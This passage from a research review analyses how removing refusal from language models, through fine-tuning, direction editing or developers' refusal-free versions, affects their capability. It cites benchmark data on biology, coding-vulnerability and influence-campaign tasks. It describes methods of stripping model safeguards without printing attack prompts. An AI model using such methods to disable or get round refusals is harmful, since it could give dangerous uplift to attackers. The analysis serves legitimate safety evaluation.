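The researchers tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and kind of tampering. They kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score that didn't reduce the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its original value. Even with this limit, every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one kind of tampering.

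The loss can depend heavily on the settings, as it did for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. When the researchers chose settings for harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. With the limit in place, at least one kind of tampering still raised its StrongREJECT score to 0.86 or more, so removing refusal did not require the drop to 18%.

The benchmark also allows comparisons between models of different sizes within two families. The table shows their StrongREJECT scores, averaged over the malicious kinds of tampering, with the 10% limit in place.

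| Family | About 1 billion or less | 1.7 billion | 3 to 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, chat | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3, base | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3, chat | 0.74 | – | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3, base | 0.57 | – | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Scores are higher at 8 billion parameters than at the smallest size in every row, but most of the rise is below 4 billion. Better answers could account for much of the rise, because the score combines willingness to answer with the quality of the answer. Scores also rise in the base models, which have had little or no training to refuse, so the rise is weak evidence that larger models lose refusal more easily.

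The 10% limit on capability loss may be harder for small models to meet. The researchers measured capability on 560 questions, so a score of 59% has a standard error of about 2 points. A 10% loss from that score is 5.9 points. For a weaker model scoring 20%, it would be only 2 points, so chance alone could rule out a setting that did no real damage. When the researchers relaxed the limit to a 20% loss, the scores of the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters rose especially sharply.

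These scores measure how harmful a model can become when its capability loss is capped at a fixed level, so they can't show whether that loss grows with model size. The researchers reported only harmfulness for their preliminary runs on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

A large fall in a model's MMLU-Pro score is a reasonable warning sign of severe damage. When the score fell by at least 10%, four other tests, covering mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions, each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. A stable MMLU-Pro score doesn't rule out other damage, since Yi's mathematics score fell sharply while its knowledge score barely changed. A benchmark can also exaggerate how much knowledge a model has lost. One Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, partly because 22% of its responses didn't give the letter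 of an option. Its score rose to 24% when a judge read the full responses.

### Coding models at three sizes

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) edited three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models. They asked each model to rewrite safe Python code so that it contained a common database vulnerability, a task the unedited models sometimes refuse. The test set had 20 longer web programs and 50 short pieces of code, and the researchers ran it three times. Three automatic checkers looked for the vulnerability, and two researchers reviewed every output that a checker flagged.

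| Share of requests | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer programs: refused before editing | 0.0% | 73.3% | 100.0% |
| Longer programs: successful before editing | 31.7% | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Longer programs: successful after editing | 25.0% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Short code: refused before editing | 6.7% | 4.7% | 100.0% |
| Short code: successful before editing | 50.0% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
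| Short code: successful after editing | 48.0% | 89.3% | 96.7% |

After editing, the two larger models refused nothing. The smallest model no longer refused any short requests, but it refused 1.7% of the longer ones (one in 60), up from none before editing. Carleo and colleagues conclude that editing makes a model willing to comply, but its ability to do so depends on its size. The smallest model's results support this, because it rarely refused even before editing and often failed by copying the safe code or changing the wrong part.

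The evidence for smooth growth with model size is weaker. Between 3 and 7 billion parameters, success rises by 65 points on the longer programs and 41 on the short code. Between 7 and 14 billion, it falls by 1.7 points on the longer programs and rises by 7.4 on the short code. There could be a threshold between 3 and 7 billion, or the two larger models may be so close to 100% that the test can't separate them.

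Success after editing depends partly on how capable the model was before, so it doesn't directly measure the capability lost. We can estimate the loss by comparing success rates before and after editing, counting only the requests that each version of the model answered. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the loss is about 20% on the longer programs and 10% on the short code. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it is about 9% on the short code, while success on the longer programs rises from 81% to 90%. The 81% is based on only 16 answers, and the requests that the unedited model answered may not be typical.

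The largest model refused everything before editing, so its original success rate is unknown. Because that rate could not have been above 100%, editing lowered it by at most about 12% on the longer programs and 3% on the short code. All these figures are rough because results vary randomly between runs. In the smallest model, success on the longer programs after editing had a standard deviation of 15 points. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the largest model lost more capability than the smaller ones.

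Carleo and colleagues removed four times as many directions from the two larger models as from the smallest, in twice as many passes, because they expected larger models to need more editing. They also rejected and repeated any edit that left too many refusals, raised perplexity too far or produced implausible code. The study therefore shows that editing can preserve this skill at all three sizes, but not that the same edit would reduce it equally in each model. All three models also ran at 4-bit precision, which may affect the smallest most.

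### Method damage and entanglement

The loss after any particular edit has two parts:

observed capability cost = entanglement + method damage

Entanglement is the smallest capability loss that any method could achieve while reducing refusal to a chosen level. Method damage is any further loss that a particular method causes. Nobody can try every method, so the smallest loss found so far is only an upper limit on entanglement. One edit that reaches the chosen level with little loss is therefore enough to show that entanglement is small, but a large loss may be due to the method.

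| Invented example | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with a crude edit | 4% | 15% |
| Loss with a precise edit | 1% | 1% |
| Refusal remaining after either edit | 2% | 2% |

Entanglement is at most 1% in both models, even though the crude edit causes almost four times as much capability loss in the large one. The Ministral models followed a similar pattern, although perplexity is a narrower measure than performance and their refusal rates did not match exactly. For the four reasoning models, the losses of 5% to 30% are upper limits based on a single kind of edit. Testing several methods on the same models, at equal refusal rates, could show how much of that loss is avoidable.

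The lowest capability losses found in models with 2 to 14 billion parameters do not rise consistently with size. Cristofano's refined edit provides the clearest perplexity evidence for this, and the coding results support this for one practical skill. Above 14 billion parameters, most of the evidence comes from short benchmarks, which could miss a loss in extended reasoning.

Measured capability loss could rise with model size even if refusal and capability did not become more entangled. A standard edit may estimate the refusal direction less accurately in a large model, or researchers may edit large models more heavily. They may also search less thoroughly for the best settings because each attempt takes more computing power. TamperBench, for example, tested 30 combinations of settings on its largest models instead of 40. A less thorough search is more likely to miss the edits that do the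 least damage, so large models could look more entangled because fewer people have tried to edit them well. Developers can avoid some of these problems by training refusal-free versions of their largest models.

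## Refusal-free versions of frontier models in developers' tests

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it could do for someone who got past its refusals, which tests of the ordinary version can't show. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training that removed its refusals and added practice in biology, it scored above the researchers' estimate of about 20% for human experts.

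Developers train refusal-free versions of their frontier models, usually called "helpful-only", for testing. These versions provide the closest public evidence on models larger than those in academic studies. Academic researchers can edit any open-weight model, and one group edited a model with about a trillion parameters, but only the developers have full access to the weights of closed frontier models. Some closed models are probably larger still, although their developers rarely publish parameter counts.

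### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues used two kinds of training to estimate how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make gpt-oss after OpenAI published its weights. Anti-refusal training teaches the model to comply with unsafe requests, while capability training is meant to improve its skill in biology or cybersecurity. Only a version given anti-refusal training alone can show how separable refusal is from capability, because capability training could hide any loss of skill caused by removing refusal.

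Anti-refusal training reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, and the researchers report that it can do so while maintaining scores on benchmarks such as GPQA. Refusal therefore seems highly separable from capability in this model. However, the researchers don't give GPQA scores from before and after the training, so the model could still have lost a point or two. They also didn't look for the least training that would remove refusals. They used OpenAI's best training methods and assumed a computing budget of at least a million dollars for the whole attack.

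They trained only the larger gpt-oss model, so the study offers no comparison between the family's two sizes.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It asked OpenAI for refusal rates before and after the training, and for how many failures came from refusal and how many from lack of ability. OpenAI responded by including results for a version with anti-refusal training only, and METR counted the request as met. METR did not repeat the experiment, and under its nondisclosure agreement it needed OpenAI's approval to publish the review.

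The full biology training raised scores on many tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to anti-refusal training and practice with a web browser. The released model never refused the cybersecurity test tasks. Capability training raised its score on the hardest hacking competitions only slightly, within the margin of error.

The researchers compared the fully trained biology version of gpt-oss with a refusal-free version of o3, an OpenAI model that had stayed below the company's "High" risk level. The gpt-oss version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in the biology comparison, but the others had not been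 given this training, so their worst-case scores could be higher. On cybersecurity, gpt-oss did no better than o3 on any test.

OpenAI concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field. That conclusion is about how dangerous the model is in absolute terms. A model can lose its refusals without losing any capability and still score below o3 because it was weaker to begin with.

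Missing knowledge could also have lowered the biology scores, since OpenAI had removed hazardous material from the pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a closed model trained on those datasets in full. The two models had similar general ability and performed about equally well in biology, so the halving apparently made little difference.

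### Paired scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, gives scores on four biology tests for both the released model and a refusal-free version. The last column shows the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of more serious risk.

| Test | Released model | Refusal-free version | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein (R², higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
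| Predicting whether bat coronaviruses can enter cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting mutations in a virus that infects bacteria and in its host's plasmids (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Identifying which protein binds to a target (higher is better) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

The refusal-free version did worse on the first test and better on the next two. Its capability was 12.5% lower on the human protein test and about 7% higher on the coronavirus test. The protein-binding test is uninformative because both versions scored zero.

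The drop on the human protein test could be noise. The models predicted results for about 200 mutations, and at that sample size an R² near 0.40 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, as large as the difference between the two versions. OpenAI averaged the results over three datasets, but these cover the same mutations, so averaging may not reduce the error much.

The refusal-free version may also have lost more capability than the table suggests, because the released model's scores understate its ability if it refused some of the tasks. The comparison isolates the effect of refusal only if the two versions were otherwise trained identically, which OpenAI's description of these tests doesn't establish. The tests are narrow, and none resembles the mathematics and general reasoning tests on which smaller models lost capability in academic studies.

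On four other biology tests, OpenAI reports only the released model, but scores it in two ways. The raw score treats refusals as failures, while the adjusted score treats them as correct answers and so gives an upper limit on ability. Nikolić and colleagues counted only the questions that a model answered, and we can estimate that score from the other two:

score on answered questions = raw score ÷ [1 − (adjusted score − raw score)]

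| Test | Raw score | Estimated score on answered questions | Adjusted score | Expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge of biological threats | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra's scores on the 60-question test of practical knowledge correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Its raw score is well below the expert level, but its score on the questions it answered is above that level. If the refused questions were harder than the rest, the second score overestimates Astra's true ability.

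OpenAI found that Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes large jumps in the reported scores mostly to safety training. If a new model refuses more but is no more capable, its adjusted score rises and its raw score falls, and either change could be mistaken for a trend in capability across generations.

### Anthropic's refusal-free versions

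Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, for chemical and biological tests that tend to provoke refusals, Anthropic took several scores from a refusal-free version saved earlier in training. It ran automated tests of more advanced biological design on the finished model. This is a sensible way to estimate risk, but it doesn't produce paired scores for calculating any loss of capability.

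In the card for the preceding model, Mythos 5, Anthropic says it did not directly compare the refusal-free version with the finished one, but expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar.

Experts who worked with the refusal-free Mythos 5.1 found that it made overoptimistic plans, sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the finished model too, but suggests they may be more pronounced in the refusal-free version. Reducing safety training could have caused this difference, or the refusal-free version, which is an earlier one, may have had less training of every kind.

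Another test gives a rough upper limit on the capability loss. Anthropic had refusal-free models run simulated political influence campaigns in two scenarios and scored them out of 32. The fully trained models refused, so there is no score to compare with. But no model can score above 32, so the loss can't exceed 1 − (score ÷ 32).

| Refusal-free model | Median scores in the two scenarios | Largest possible capability cost |
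|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 and 28.5 | 8% and 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 and 26.0 | 27% and 19% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 and 23.5 | 25% and 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 and 22.0 | 42% and 31% |

For Mythos 5.1, the limits are low enough to rule out a large loss on this task. The higher limits for the other models don't mean they lost more, since a model that was weaker to begin with would also score lower. Anthropic considers the test saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the strongest models, so Mythos 5.1 could have lost abilities that the scoring doesn't measure.

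These scores also show that willingness alone is not enough for a model to succeed, as Carleo and colleagues found with coding models. Anthropic judged that the refusal-free Opus 5 was still well below the level needed to run such a campaign autonomously.

The refusal-free versions of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 still sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, so a low score may partly reflect refusal. Anthropic describes the version in the influence tests as having had "reduced harmlessness training", so it may never have learned to refuse as firmly as the finished model. Comparing the two would then measure how much capability is lost by adding refusal, which could differ from how much is lost by removing it later.

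### Trained refusal and external safeguards

Developers also place safeguards around a model, such as a classifier that checks a request and can block it or send it to a less capable model. Switching off the classifier leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it provides no evidence about how refusal and capability are connected inside the network.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 as two configurations of the same model weights. Fable 5.1, the public version, has stricter safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users.

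These safeguards can change benchmark scores. Anthropic reports that the previous public version, Fable 5, scored about as well as Mythos 5 when its classifiers did not intervene, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 when they did. In one security test of Fable 5.1 as a coding agent, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses. Anyone who assumed that Fable 5.1 wrote all the answers could mistake the older model's limitations for a loss of capability caused by safety training.

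Mythos 5.1 is not a refusal-free version either. In a test without the additional production safeguards, it refused 90.3% of malicious requests to a coding agent and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. The agent's standard instructions may have contributed to the refusals, but most of them presumably come from training. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 therefore can't show how removing the model's trained refusals would affect its abilities.

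Some published results don't separate the effect of training from that of external safeguards. In an April 2026 update on elections, Anthropic reported that its latest models refused nearly every influence-operation task with "safeguards and training in place". Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks.

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without its production classifiers, so those results reflect trained refusal. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. That refusal is in the weights, but it depends on a signal from outside the model.

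Trained refusal matters more for open-weight models, because people who run a model themselves can leave out external classifiers. The gpt-oss study is therefore more useful for judging separability than a comparison of two access levels for a closed model.

### The missing size comparison

None of these tests compares models of different sizes from one family. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture and training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. The size of gpt-oss is public, but the model is smaller than several open-weight models that academic researchers have already edited.

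The developers also test their own models, and outsiders can't easily check the results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but OpenAI did not release the retrained weights.

A developer could fill this gap by training refusal-free versions of two model sizes from one family and running the same benchmarks before and after. Each model would also need a control copy that gets the same amount of extra training with no change to its refusals, because skills gained from that training could otherwise hide a loss. For example, if the original and the refusal-free version both score 80 but the control scores 84, the refusal-free version shows no loss against the original but a loss of about 5% (1 − 80/84) against the control. The developer could publish these losses without revealing either parameter count, as long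 as it said which model was larger.
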